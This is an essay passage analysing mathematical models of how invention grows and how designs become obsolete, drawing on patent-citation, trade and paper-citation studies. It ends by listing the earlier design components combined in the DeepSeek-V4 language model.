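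Ageing can explain this only if patents age steeply enough to stop an explosion. We can check whether they do from citations, because each patent lists earlier patents relevant to it.

In *Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues analysed more than 16 million citations that US patents made between 1975 and 1999. Like Solé and colleagues, they measured a patent's age by the number of later patents. A patent was most likely to be cited when about 200,000 newer ones existed, which took around 15 months at the pace of the late 1990s. After that, its likelihood of being cited declined as a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. Because this exponent is above 1, the usable stock would stay bounded with this kernel, and growth could not explode whatever the number of ingredients.

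Higham, Governale and colleagues (2016) found a different curve in *Fame and Obsolescence*. They counted citations up to 2007 to patents granted in 1998, and corrected for the growing number of patents that could cite them. After about two and a half years, the citation rate fell exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every five to six years. It fell a little faster in computing, electronics and medicine than in mechanical engineering. Ten years of data cannot rule out a slower decline later, so this result is compatible with a long tail of citations to very old patents. Higham and colleagues also measured age in years, whereas the model of Solé and colleagues does not.

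The two studies disagree about the shape of the curve, but both find a decline steep enough to keep the usable stock bounded if age is counted in patents. This supports the idea that ageing could prevent an explosion, but less strongly than it seems to, because a citation is a legal record of related work. Inventors, their attorneys and patent examiners all add citations, and many of the cited patents cover designs that are not used in the new invention. An inventor may also use a very old design, such as the screw, without anybody citing a patent for it.

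The model's fixed k is also questionable. Csárdi and colleagues found that the average patent made 4.69 citations in 1975 and 10.66 in 1999. If citations do reflect ingredients, then k, the number of ingredients, more than doubled over that period.

Steady growth can also be explained without ageing. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied the technology codes that US examiners assign to each patent to describe what is new about it. Their results support the idea that inventors combine technologies. Of all patents granted from 1790 to 2010, 77% carry at least two codes, and about 60% of new patents introduce a combination of codes that nobody had patented before. Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870. Patents and combinations kept growing after that, but new codes became so rare that the set of codes is now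 nearly static.

If the codes are the real ingredients, most new patents add nothing new to combine, and the feedback that drives the pairwise model is missing. Bellina and colleagues estimate that by 2020 it took about 821 new patents to produce one new code. In their model, which treats codes as the ingredients, the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, so the model gives exponential growth in patents over that period without any obsolescence. The ageing model, by contrast, produces lasting exponential growth only when k is exactly 1/(1 − γ), and there is no obvious reason for real technology to meet this condition.

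The codes may make the ingredients look more static than they are. When the patent office creates a code, it also reclassifies older patents that used the technology, which can make a technology look older than its code. A code is also much broader than a design, so two patents with the same code may contain quite different components, and a later inventor could combine either of them with something else. The truth may well lie between the two models, with some patents becoming new ingredients and most of them not. We cannot tell from patent totals alone, because both models can produce a curve without an explosion.

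The recent plateau in patent grants is also not good evidence for the linear growth that exponential ageing predicts. The number of grants depends on how many applications examiners can process. IFI CLAIMS reports more than 788,000 unexamined applications, up from 540,000 in 2018, and fewer examiners than a year earlier. Grants also depend on how much companies choose to patent. IBM received more than 8,600 patents in 2021 but just under 2,200 in 2025, after it stopped pursuing high numbers, and other firms keep fast-moving technology secret. Applications also fell by 9% in 2025, so examiner capacity does not fully explain the plateau, but neither grants nor applications are a direct count of inventions.

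Solé and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out limits on the resources available for developing new technologies. They cite Weitzman's argument about processing capacity but do not build it into their equations. They also treat all designs of the same age as interchangeable and do not represent the network of links between particular designs. Leaving out resource limits is probably the most serious omission. In the numerical example, the pace of invention rises from 20 to 200,000 designs per unit of time with no increase in researchers or budgets. In a real field, a shortage of either could make the pace of invention level off long before ageing did.

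## Does it matter whether designs expire with time or are pushed out by newer ones?

Whether obsolescence prevents an explosion depends on whether old designs drop out because time passes (calendar ageing) or because new designs arrive (displacement ageing). In the abstract of their 2014 preprint, Solé and colleagues write that no explosion occurs if ageing has "a characteristic time scale". In their model, a design's age is the number of newer designs. The claim would be wrong if age were measured in years, because a field that starts with enough designs still explodes even if each one expires after a certain number of years.

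### Designs that expire with time

Suppose that each year researchers stop using a fixed share δ (delta) of the usable designs, regardless of age. If designs combine in pairs, the usable stock S follows

dS/dt = μS² − δS

The first term is the number of new designs per year and the second is the number lost. The stock grows whenever S is above δ/μ.

The trick from the pairwise model works here too. Without ageing, 1/S falls at the constant rate μ. Ageing pushes it back up at the rate δ/S, but this push weakens as S grows. So once 1/S begins to fall, it falls faster and faster, and it still reaches zero at a definite date:

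t* = −(1/δ) ln(1 − δ/(μS₀))

where S₀ is the initial stock. The table applies this to the earlier example, with 1,000 designs and μ at 0.0001 a year.

| Share lost per year (δ) | Average life of a design | Explosion requires more than | Explosion, starting from 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | – | year 10 |
| 1% | 100 years | 100 designs | year 10.5 |
| 5% | 20 years | 500 designs | year 13.9 |
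| 9% | 11 years | 900 designs | year 25.6 |
| 9.9% | 10.1 years | 990 designs | year 46.5 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1,000 designs | never: the stock stays at 1,000 |
| 20% | 5 years | 2,000 designs | never: the stock shrinks |

Calendar ageing has a large effect only near the threshold. At δ = 9%, the field starts with 1,000 designs, gains 100 a year and loses 90, so the stock takes about 19 years to double. But at 2,000 designs it gains 400 a year and loses 180, and at 10,000 it gains 10,000 and loses 900. The explosion comes less than seven years after the first doubling.

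Ageing has little effect when growth is close to exploding, because almost every design is young by then. In the example without ageing, half of the designs are less than about five weeks old when the stock reaches 100,000, and less than four days old when it reaches a million, so a rule that retires designs after a decade or so would retire almost none of them. With δ at 5%, the field has lost only about 3,800 designs by the time it has a million in use.

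A fixed lifetime fails to prevent the explosion for the same reason. Suppose every design works perfectly for exactly 11 years and then becomes useless. If the 1,000 initial designs are all new in year 0, the explosion still comes in year 10, without delay, because no design has expired by then.

Shorter lifetimes raise the number of designs needed for an explosion, but that threshold stays finite. If half of the designs dropped out every year, for example, an explosion would require about 6,900 designs instead of 500. The threshold also falls if researchers get better at combining designs. A field with 1,000 designs that loses 15% of them a year would shrink, because the threshold at that rate of loss is 1,500. But if a new tool doubled μ, the threshold would fall to 750, and the same field would explode in about nine years.

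The effect of ageing also depends on how many earlier designs each new one builds on. If each builds on only one, new designs and losses both rise in proportion to the stock, so ageing permanently lowers the exponential growth rate. If each combines two or more, new designs rise faster than losses, so ageing matters less as the stock grows.

A delay before anyone can build on a new design would have more effect than an expiry date, because it affects young designs. If the delay is fixed, the number of designs stays finite at every date, but it can still grow extremely fast, as in the yearly steps of the first section.

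### Extinction in the adjacent possible

The same result appears in a different family of models. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible, lets items combine in groups of any size. In its simplest form, with M items at step t, it is

M(t + 1) = (1 − δ)M(t) + α(2^M(t) − M(t) − 1)

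The last bracket counts the possible groups of two or more items, and α (alpha) is the share of those groups that yield a new item at each step. A share δ (delta) of the existing items goes extinct at each step, however many new ones appear, so this extinction is calendar ageing. Bellina and colleagues include the same extinction term in their continuous version but set it to zero in their applications.

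*The TAP equation* calculates the effect of extinction starting with two items and an α of 0.01. The two items form one possible group, so on average 0.01 new items appear in the first step. An extinction rate of 0.005 removes the same number, so it is the critical rate. Cortês and colleagues count a run as having blown up when it passes ten billion items.

| Share extinct per step | Steps until blow-up |
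|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never |

Even at 99.98% of the critical rate, extinction makes the blow-up take only about eight times as long. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between the extinction rate and the critical rate adds about 180 steps, so a long delay requires the two to be almost exactly equal. Cortês and colleagues conclude that extinction soon either dominates or becomes negligible, and that its rate is "not a very crucial parameter". With ten items at the start and the same α, the critical rate would exceed 100% per step, so no extinction rate could prevent the blow-up.

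In the model, people can also make new items by modifying a single existing one. New items of this kind and extinctions both occur in proportion to the number of existing items, so only the difference between the two rates matters. If modification adds 3% per step and extinction removes 2%, the number of items grows as if modification added 1% and nothing went extinct. Steady improvement of individual designs can therefore completely offset the loss of designs that expire with time, even before combinations become important.

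Villani and Serra (2023), in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, also conclude that extinction can slow the early phase, but that if it allows any growth, the combination terms eventually dominate. They also give an exact solution for the case with at most two parents. Their formula has a positive term for single-parent inventions, and making that term negative gives the explosion dates in the table above.

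Villani and Serra object that the TAP equation ignores the age of items. It gives an item from the beginning the same chance of producing something new as one from the last step, which could overstate growth. This criticism is fair for the early phase. But if age means elapsed time, accounting for age would make little difference near the explosion, when hardly any items are old.

### When chance decides

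In these equations the starting stock determines the outcome. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, make invention and extinction random instead. They prove that such a process eventually either explodes or loses every item, and that the expected time until then is finite. It can't stay at a steady size forever, because a run of extinctions or inventions will eventually push it out of balance.

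They simulated a case that starts very close to balance, with 10 items. At first, about 0.105 new items appear per step, while 0.1 go extinct. Of the ten runs, seven exploded and three died out. The runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards. At that size, roughly 1.7 new items appear for each one lost.

Chance matters mainly when the stock is small and near the threshold. If the extinction rate in this example were half as high, the probability of losing all ten items would be at most about one in a thousand, according to an upper limit given by Steel and colleagues. A research field with thousands of designs, well above its threshold, is therefore very unlikely to die out by chance.

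Their theorem also holds if the extinction rate changes over time, as long as it stays below a fixed limit. So designs may expire faster in some decades than in others without changing the possible outcomes. Under displacement ageing, the extinction rate has no such limit because it rises with the pace of invention.

### Designs that newer ones push out

*Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution* (2009) includes displacement in a model of markets, where new goods can become components of later ones or drive existing ones out. In the simplest version for research, each new design retires a fixed share γ of the usable stock:

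dS/dN = 1 − γS

The 1 is the new design and γS is the number of older designs it retires. If γ is 0.0005, a new design retires an average of half a design when 1,000 are in use and one when 2,000 are in use, at which point the stock stops growing. This is the previous section's exponential kernel written another way, with the same ceiling of 1/γ and the same eventual linear growth.

The next table compares the two kinds of ageing in two fields that both start with 1,000 usable designs and at first produce 100 new ones a year and lose 50. In one field, 5% of the stock expires every year. In the other, each new design pushes out 0.05% of the stock. The comparison follows from the two equations and is not taken from a paper.

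| Year | Usable stock, no ageing | Usable stock, calendar ageing | Usable stock, displacement ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,397 | 1,276 |
| 10 | infinite | 2,847 | 1,564 |
| 13 | no value | 11,840 | 1,709 |
| 13.9 | no value | infinite | 1,744 |
| 20 | no value | no value | 1,909 |

After five years the two fields differ by less than 10%, and it would be hard to tell from their output how each one's designs age. Nine years later, the field whose designs expire with time has exploded. The field whose designs are pushed out by newer ones is approaching a ceiling of 2,000 usable designs and a final pace of 400 new ones a year. Its designs last about 20 years on average at the beginning but five at the end, only because their successors arrive faster.

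The difference comes from how quickly losses rise as S grows. When designs are combined in pairs, μS² new ones appear each year. Losses from expiry with time are proportional to S, so they grow more slowly than the additions. Losses from displacement are proportional to S³, because each new design retires a share of S. These losses are small at first but always grow to match the additions.

If designs in a field expire with time and newer designs also push them out, this displacement eventually sets the limit, however weak it is. But very weak displacement still allows an explosion in the practical sense.

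### A share of the stock or a fixed number?

The ceiling also depends on each new design retiring a *share* of the stock. Suppose instead that each one retires a fixed number c of older designs, and that c is below 1. If c is 0.5, for example, every two new designs retire one old one. The usable stock then grows by 1 − c with each new design, so it keeps pace with the total, and the explosion still occurs. In the worked example, its date moves from year 10 to year 10/(1 − c):

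| Older designs retired by each new one (c) | Explosion |
|---|---|
| 0 | year 10 |
| 0.5 | year 20 |
| 0.9 | year 100 |
| 0.99 | year 1,000 |
| 1 | never: 100 new designs every year |

Which version is more realistic depends on what a new design competes with. If a better compressor replaces one older compressor and leaves the rest of engineering alone, it is reasonable to assume that each new design pushes out a fixed number of old ones. If all designs compete for the attention of the same researchers, who can only keep so many in mind, it is more reasonable to assume that each new design pushes out a share of the stock, since a larger stock means more designs have to go.

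The two versions are easy to confuse in data. When 1,000 designs are in use, retiring 0.05% of the stock is the same as retiring half a design. We could tell them apart only by checking whether the number retired per new design rises as the stock grows.

### A general test for an explosion

In every case so far except calendar ageing, the usable stock is a function of the total number of designs, S(N), so a single test applies to all these cases. The test is derived here and does not come from a paper on innovation, though the mathematics behind it is old.

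If dN/dt = μS(N)ᵏ, the wait for the next design is about 1/(μSᵏ) years. Adding up the waits for all future designs gives the time needed to invent infinitely many:

T = (1/μ) ∫ dN/S(N)ᵏ, taken from N₀ to infinity

An explosion occurs if and only if this integral is finite, and T is then the date of the explosion. In the pairwise model without ageing, the wait for the next design is about 3.7 days at the start and about a third of a second once there are a million designs. The infinitely many waits add up to ten years.

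W. F. Osgood published the underlying result in 1898. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) states it for any quantity whose growth rate depends only on its current level. Steel and colleagues use the equivalent sum for their random model without extinction, adding the expected waits to get the expected date of the explosion.

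| How the usable stock grows | Explosion? | Growth of N if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| S stays below a ceiling | never, for any k | linear at most |
| S grows as the logarithm of N | never, for any k | a little faster than linear |
| S grows as N to the power a | if a × k is above 1 | exponential if a × k = 1, slower if it is below 1 |
| S is a fixed fraction of N | if k is above 1 | exponential if k = 1 |

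If S has an upper bound, every wait lasts at least some minimum time, so infinitely many waits take infinite time. If S is a power of N, the test gives the same condition as the power-law kernel in the previous section, with a = 1 − γ. The last row covers the case where each new design retires a fixed number of older ones.

The logarithmic case is less reassuring than the table suggests. Any fixed power of ln N eventually falls below N, so the integral is infinite. But with ten ingredients per design, (ln N)¹⁰ stays above N until there are more than three quadrillion designs. Until then, the field would grow faster than an exponential at the rate μ.

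The test also shows that, with pairs, S can grow slightly faster than the square root of N without causing a finite-time explosion. Suppose S grows as the square root of N ln N. Then dN/dt is proportional to N ln N, and the integral is still infinite, though only just. N grows as the double exponential that Ord describes.

If designs can combine in groups of any size, as in the TAP equation, the pace of invention depends on 2 raised to the power S. Displacement of a fixed share still keeps the pace finite, because it puts a ceiling on S. But the final pace could be enormous. With a ceiling of 2,000 designs, 2²⁰⁰⁰ has 603 digits. A stock that grows logarithmically no longer rules out a finite-time explosion. If S is twice the base-2 logarithm of N, then 2 to the power S is N², which is fast enough to cause one.

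Designs that expire with time need separate treatment because S then depends on the speed of invention as well as on N. Close to an explosion, the few designs lost hardly matter, so S is nearly equal to N, which puts the field in the last row of the table.

### Do inventions age by years or by newer inventions?

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of ageing is *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (1993), in which the economists Ricardo Caballero and Adam Jaffe used patent citations to measure how old ideas contribute to new ones. In the paper, an idea's usefulness depends on how far it has spread and how obsolete it has become. It spreads with calendar time, because inventors take time to learn about it, but its obsolescence depends on the number of later inventions.

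They sampled one in every hundred patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992, which gave them 12,592 patents and more than 80,000 citations, some to patents from the nineteenth century. They then fitted two versions of the model, one in which usefulness declines with the years between two patents and one in which it declines with the number of patents granted in between. The second version fitted clearly better, reducing the sum of squared errors by about 30%.

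The fuller estimates put obsolescence at about 3% a year at the start of the twentieth century and 10 to 12% in 1990. Displacement ageing predicts such an increase when invention speeds up, but calendar ageing at a fixed rate does not. The increase is weaker evidence than the comparison of fits because it comes from a model that already ties obsolescence to the number of inventions. The analysis also treats citations as a sign that inventors used the earlier idea, which is often untrue.

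If ideas spread instantly, the usable stock in this model settles at a constant, as it does with the exponential kernel. Caballero and Jaffe illustrate this with two economies in which researchers are equally productive, even though one economy invents twice as fast as the other.

When ideas take time to spread, more of the faster economy's ideas become obsolete before other inventors hear of them. Caballero and Jaffe estimate that the delay averages one to two years. Adding a 16-month delay to the displacement example above lowers its final pace from 400 new designs a year to about 283, though this calculation is not in their paper. Fast communication would recover most of this loss, but it couldn't raise the ceiling of 2,000 usable designs.

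The capabilities of designs could grow rapidly even if their number does not explode. In Caballero and Jaffe's model, each new idea raises product quality by the same percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth in quality.

Trade data support the same conclusion as the patent data. In *Empirical confirmation of creative destruction from world trade data*, Klimek, Hausmann and Thurner (2011) followed about 800 export categories from roughly 200 countries between 1984 and 2000. When new products appeared among a country's exports, other products tended to disappear within the next three years. Disappearances came before new products no more often than in surrogate data made for comparison. If products simply expired with time, they would have no obvious reason to disappear after new ones arrived.

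Appearances clearly outnumbered disappearances in these data, which fits both versions. If each new product pushes out a fixed number of old ones, that number would be below one, and the explosion would be delayed. But a field that loses a share of its stock would also gain more than it loses until it reaches its ceiling. The comparison with research is imperfect too, because a product that one country stops exporting may survive in another, whereas a design that researchers everywhere have abandoned contributes nothing.

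The evidence for displacement looks weaker in science. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, argue that the theory of recombinant growth treats ideas only as complements, although a new idea can also be a substitute for an old one. They measured disruption in 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024 by how far each paper drew later citations away from the works it cites. Papers with unusual combinations of sources tended to be less disruptive, and most research extended the dominant ideas instead of overturning them.

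If most papers replace nothing, the average paper could retire well under one older idea. I would not conclude that much from the result, because a paper can fall out of use without any single successor replacing it. Thousands of later papers may each take a little of its attention, and a measure of whether one paper displaces its own sources would then record little disruption. Li and colleagues also find that methods displace earlier work more often than theories do, and most research designs are closer to methods.

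Their examples suggest a more serious problem for the ceiling, which is that some designs may never be displaced. Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on a technique for measuring protein is still among the most cited in molecular biology, because nothing has displaced the technique. A few such designs would make no difference, since they add only a fixed amount to the usable stock. But if one in ten new designs were permanent, then in the example with a ceiling of 2,000, the permanent designs would accumulate without limit and the explosion would return after about 62 years. If only one in a hundred were permanent, it would take about 500 years.

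## Can obsolescence drive innovation, or make it collapse?

In the models of the last two sections, obsolescence can only hold innovation back. Those models also leave out the people who do the research. *Idea engines*, by Lee, Kempes and West (2024), describes a population of agents, which can be scientists, firms or organisms, occupying a set of ideas that grows at one edge and disappears at the other. In this model, faster obsolescence can speed up innovation, but obsolescence that is too fast leaves almost no ideas.

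### A line of ideas with two moving edges

The ideas form a line from the newest, at position 0, to the oldest. The line contains L ideas, and n(x) agents work on the idea at position x. Five other quantities determine what happens. The last column gives values for a worked example that is not in the paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | New agents per year, spread evenly over all ideas | 20 |
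| r | Rate at which each agent places a copy of itself on the next newer idea | 1 a year |
| r_d | Rate at which each agent leaves | 1 a year |
| I | Innovativeness: how easily agents on the newest idea find the next one | 1 |
| r_o | Number of ideas that become obsolete per year, always the oldest first | varies |

A "copy" could be a spin-off company that starts with slightly newer technology than its parent. The length of the line changes at the rate

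dL/dt = rI n(0) − r_o

The first term is the pace of discovery, which depends only on the agents at the newest idea. The second is the pace of obsolescence, which is a fixed number of ideas per year regardless of how many ideas exist or how fast new ones arrive. It therefore differs from both calendar and displacement ageing as defined earlier.

The number of agents on each idea follows

dn(x)/dt = G/L + r n(x + 1) − r_d n(x) − rI n(0)[n(x) − n(x − 1)]

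The first three terms represent newcomers, copies arriving from the next older idea, and departures. The last term only adjusts for position, because each discovery moves every existing idea one place back in the line.

### Balance, unlimited growth or collapse

The line keeps a constant length when discovery matches obsolescence, which requires n(0) = r_o/(rI). Faster obsolescence then leads to faster innovation. When old ideas disappear more quickly, the line gets shorter, and the same number of newcomers spread over fewer ideas. More of them land on the newest idea, so discovery speeds up until it matches obsolescence.

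To find the length at which this happens, Lee and colleagues assume that the second-newest idea has twice as many agents as the newest. Setting dn(0)/dt to zero then gives

L = GIr / (r_o(r_o + r_d − 2r))

The denominator falls to zero as r_o + r_d approaches 2r, so the line grows forever if

r_o + r_d ≤ 2r

At the other extreme, it collapses when L falls to about 1, which happens when r_o/r exceeds

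1 − r_d/2r + √((1 − r_d/2r)² + GI/r)

In the example, the line grows without limit if fewer than one idea a year becomes obsolete, and collapses if more than five do.

| Ideas lost per year | New ideas per year | Ideas in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 | no limit: about one more every two years |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 182 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 64 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | about 3 |
| above 5 | – | collapse |

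Obsolescence can therefore drive innovation, but it leaves fewer ideas in use. Raising the losses from 1.1 ideas a year to 3 nearly triples the pace of discovery, but leaves about three ideas in use instead of 182. Collapse doesn't end all activity, because newcomers keep arriving. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, a collapsed line repeatedly shrinks to a single idea and then grows a little.

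The unlimited growth that Lee and colleagues call "runaway innovation" eventually becomes linear, so it is not a finite-time explosion. Once the line is long, few newcomers land on the newest idea, and other agents can reach it only by copying themselves forward one step at a time. The number of agents on the newest idea levels off at roughly (2r − r_d)/(rI), so the line lengthens at a constant rate of about 2r − r_d − r_o. Lee and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their equations. Growth is slower than the exponential growth of designs with one ingredient each, because here only the newest idea can lead to another.

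The published condition for unlimited growth also seems too loose. It allows r_d to be up to almost 2r, but unlimited growth requires r_d to be no higher than r. If agents leave faster than they copy themselves (r_d > r), their total number can't exceed G/(r_d − r), so a growing line would spread them ever more thinly until discovery fell behind the losses.

Neither the number of newcomers nor innovativeness appears in that condition, so raising them can't make the line grow forever, though it does make a stable line longer and protect it from collapse. If the example had 0.11 newcomers a year instead of 20, the line would be stable only with losses of between 1 and 1.1 ideas a year. When the stable range is this narrow, chance matters a great deal, and in the simulations, ideas flourish for long periods before the line collapses again.

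### What the data can and cannot show

Lee and colleagues compared the model's distribution of agents along the line with data on firms, viruses and citations. For firms, they used the labour costs of American metal-stamping companies and the cost efficiency of 11,410 Indian companies. For the virus that causes COVID-19, they counted strains by their number of mutations since the first known strain. The model reproduced the general shape in each case, a rise to a lopsided peak and then a decline. It missed sudden surges, such as the one when the Delta variant arrived. They attribute these surges to a change in the rates themselves.

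The comparison with firms is a weak test because it is unclear which firms are innovative. In metal stamping, Lee and colleagues place the low-cost firms at the innovative end, but in the Indian data the model fits best with the inefficient firms there. They suggest this is because new technologies are often expensive at first, which is plausible. But since the model can fit with either group at the innovative end, a good fit is little evidence of which firms innovate.

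Citations to papers and patents peak soon after publication and then decline slowly, the mirror image of the other distributions. Lee and colleagues therefore reversed the model for science, so that agents copy themselves onto older ideas and a new idea enters only when an old one becomes obsolete. They conclude that scientific progress reflects a "consensus that waits on old ideas to go obsolete".

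They fitted this version to the first ten years of citations to 1,369 physics papers from 1980 and the first five years of citations to 21,896 electrical and electronic patents filed in 1990, then compared its predictions with later citations. The predicted curves had roughly the right shape but tended to be too low in later years. Those years matter most for an explosion because later citations reflect how long old work stays in use.

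The fit is also poor evidence that scientific progress depends on old ideas dying out first, because Caballero and Jaffe's model produces the same kind of curve without that assumption. Lee and colleagues had a lot of freedom in fitting the data, with four parameters in the model and two more to match its units to the data.

All the systems in the study appeared fairly close to the boundary of unlimited growth. The data can't show whether nature favours such systems or researchers just prefer to study lively ones.

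### One path to an idea, or many

A line allows only one route to each idea. *Innovation-exnovation dynamics on trees and trusses*, by Lee and Ortega-Díaz (2025), replaces the line with K parallel branches, which can represent separate research directions. The paper uses "exnovation" to mean the loss of old ideas. Each idea leads to the next one in its own branch and, with a probability called the connectivity, to the next idea in each of the other branches.

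If the connectivity is 0, each idea has a single predecessor, as a species does on an evolutionary tree. If it is 1, any idea can follow from any idea in the previous generation, and the network looks like a truss, the criss-cross frame that supports a roof. Lee and Ortega-Díaz think technology is closer to a truss. Electric cars, for example, could have become dominant before petrol ones.

Connections between branches speed up discovery because an advance in one branch can open up the next idea in others, but they also spread obsolescence. For a given number of agents on the newest ideas, full connectivity makes the edge of innovation and the edge of obsolescence both move K times as fast. The agents still copy themselves at the same rate as before, so the edge of obsolescence can more easily overtake them.

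Their formula for the boundary of collapse shows how large the effect can be. The figures here were calculated from that formula for 12 branches, using the inflow of agents and the innovativeness from one of their main examples and assuming that agents leave as fast as they copy themselves. Unconnected branches collapse when each loses more than about 11 ideas in the time an agent takes to make one copy. With full connectivity, they collapse when the underlying rate of loss exceeds about 3.

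More connections also make unlimited growth less likely. When Lee and Ortega-Díaz lowered the connectivity from a half to a quarter, unlimited growth occurred under a wider range of conditions. With many branches, only a small range of connectivity separates unlimited growth from collapse.

Lee told the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where both researchers work, that "almost every path leads to extinction" in highly connected systems. The paper's more specific finding is that the region where the system is stable and has more than one agent per idea becomes very thin. Another stable state, which the researchers call "Byzantine", has a great many ideas, few agents on each and little change. It occurs when obsolescence is slow and agents leave faster than they copy themselves, which fits the corrected condition above. In another region, whether the system settles down or grows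 forever depends on its starting point.

They also simulated the branches with random events, starting from the predicted steady states. More branches died out than the equations implied, especially near the boundary of collapse, and branches that collapsed did not recover.

The link between connections and collapse depends heavily on the assumption that obsolescence spreads as easily as discovery. In research, it is at least as plausible that obsolescence spreads less easily, because losing one route to a design should matter less if engineers can reach it by others. In a version of the model where an idea survives as long as any of its predecessors does, connections might well protect a field.

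Connectivity is also different from the number of ingredients in a design. In a truss, any one of several predecessors is enough to reach the next idea, but a combination needs all its ingredients. Lee and Ortega-Díaz leave combinations for future work, and Christopher Kempes told the Complexity Science Hub that the earlier model still has to be connected with theories of how existing technologies combine. These results therefore don't overturn the finding that more ingredients bring an explosion closer.

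### Forgotten, unfashionable or merely ordinary

Whether a collapse is permanent depends on what happens to the old ideas. In *Synthesis of innovation and obsolescence*, Lee, Kempes and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies that people permanently forget from those that become unpopular. Their examples of irreversible loss are Roman cement and Damascus steel, because people lost the knowledge of how to make the original materials. Vinyl records only went out of fashion and later became popular again.

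A design can also be in use everywhere and still be obsolete as a source of new designs. Nails, the synthesis's example, are common but may have hardly any influence on further innovation. Counting a design's users is therefore not enough to tell whether it still contributes to innovation.

A field that runs short of ideas can return to old designs if researchers have only lost interest in them. The two models above do not include this possibility, because in them an idea that passes the edge of obsolescence can never be recovered. They may therefore overestimate the risk of lasting collapse in fields that keep good records.

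People sometimes make ideas obsolete on purpose. The synthesis describes regulators who remove some technologies to encourage others, which frees money and attention for new work. Keeping an old design can also drive innovation. The director of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused to give up one type of gyroscope while the rest of the industry moved on. To keep up, the laboratory's engineers had to improve almost everything around it, including machining, measurement, clean rooms and bearings.

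### What a collapse would require

Obsolescence can end growth. Calendar ageing does so in fields that start with too few designs, and in the models here even a field with many ideas can collapse if losses rise or newcomers stop arriving.

But this can happen only if old ideas keep disappearing when few new ones arrive. Under pure displacement ageing, losses stop when invention stops, so a field can stagnate but can't lose its whole stock. A collapse needs another cause of obsolescence. In AI research, for example, old code might stop running on new hardware, or the people who understood a method might leave. Good archives and maintenance would limit both losses, so collapse seems much less likely than a slowdown.

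Neither Lee, Kempes and West nor Lee and Ortega-Díaz fitted their model to AI research. The synthesis comes closest, with data from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Few entries there beat the best score so far, but the synthesis doesn't use these data to estimate how fast methods become obsolete. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks the birth and death of scientific ideas with a different growth model, taken from ecology. It counts an established idea as dead when fewer than ten papers a year mention it for three years in a row, but allows it to revive later. Without similar estimates of how AI designs enter and leave use, we can't tell which of the three outcomes applies to AI research.

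## How much of a new AI system is made from earlier ones?

The transformer of 2017 combined at least four earlier designs, and the language models of 2026 combine many more. The k in the equations is a narrower measure than the number of parts, and for most AI research it is probably one or two.

### The parts of DeepSeek-V4

In April 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V4, which the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes in unusual detail. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The table lists the main earlier designs in the model and the researchers who published them. Except for RMSNorm, each year is that of the publication DeepSeek's engineers cite, and a few of the designs first appeared somewhat earlier.

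| Component | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention step | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Lets each token consult only the most relevant parts of the earlier text | DeepSeek, 2025 |
| Multi-query attention | Lets all of a layer's attention units share one record of earlier tokens | Shazeer, 2019 |
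| Attention sink | Lets an attention unit ignore nearly everything when nothing is relevant | Xiao and colleagues, 2024 |
| Rotary position embedding | Marks a token's position by rotating part of the list of numbers that represents it | Su and colleagues, 2024 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Widen the shortcuts past each layer without letting signals grow out of control | Xie and colleagues, 2026 |
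| DeepSeekMoE | Divides part of each layer into hundreds of "experts", of which only a few process each token | Dai and colleagues, 2024 |
| Loss-free load balancing | Spreads the tokens evenly among the experts | Wang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Hash routing | Assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, here in the first three layers | Roller and colleagues, 2021 |
| SwiGLU | Determines how strongly the units inside an expert respond | Shazeer, 2020 |
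| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict further ahead than the next token | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 |
| Muon | Adjusts most of the parameters during training | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the remaining parameters | Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017 |
| GRPO | Rewards answers that score better than other answers to the same question | DeepSeek, 2025 |
| On-policy distillation | Trains the model on its own text, with guidance from teacher models | Gu and colleagues, 2024 |
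| Quantisation-aware training | Prepares the model to run with less precise numbers | Jacob and colleagues, 2018 |

Five of these 17 designs came from DeepSeek itself, and the rest came from elsewhere, including Google and Meta. The list could easily be longer. Muon, for example, contains a method for speeding up optimisation that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. A list based only on citations would leave out RMSNorm, for which the engineers cite no paper, presumably because everyone in the field already knows it.

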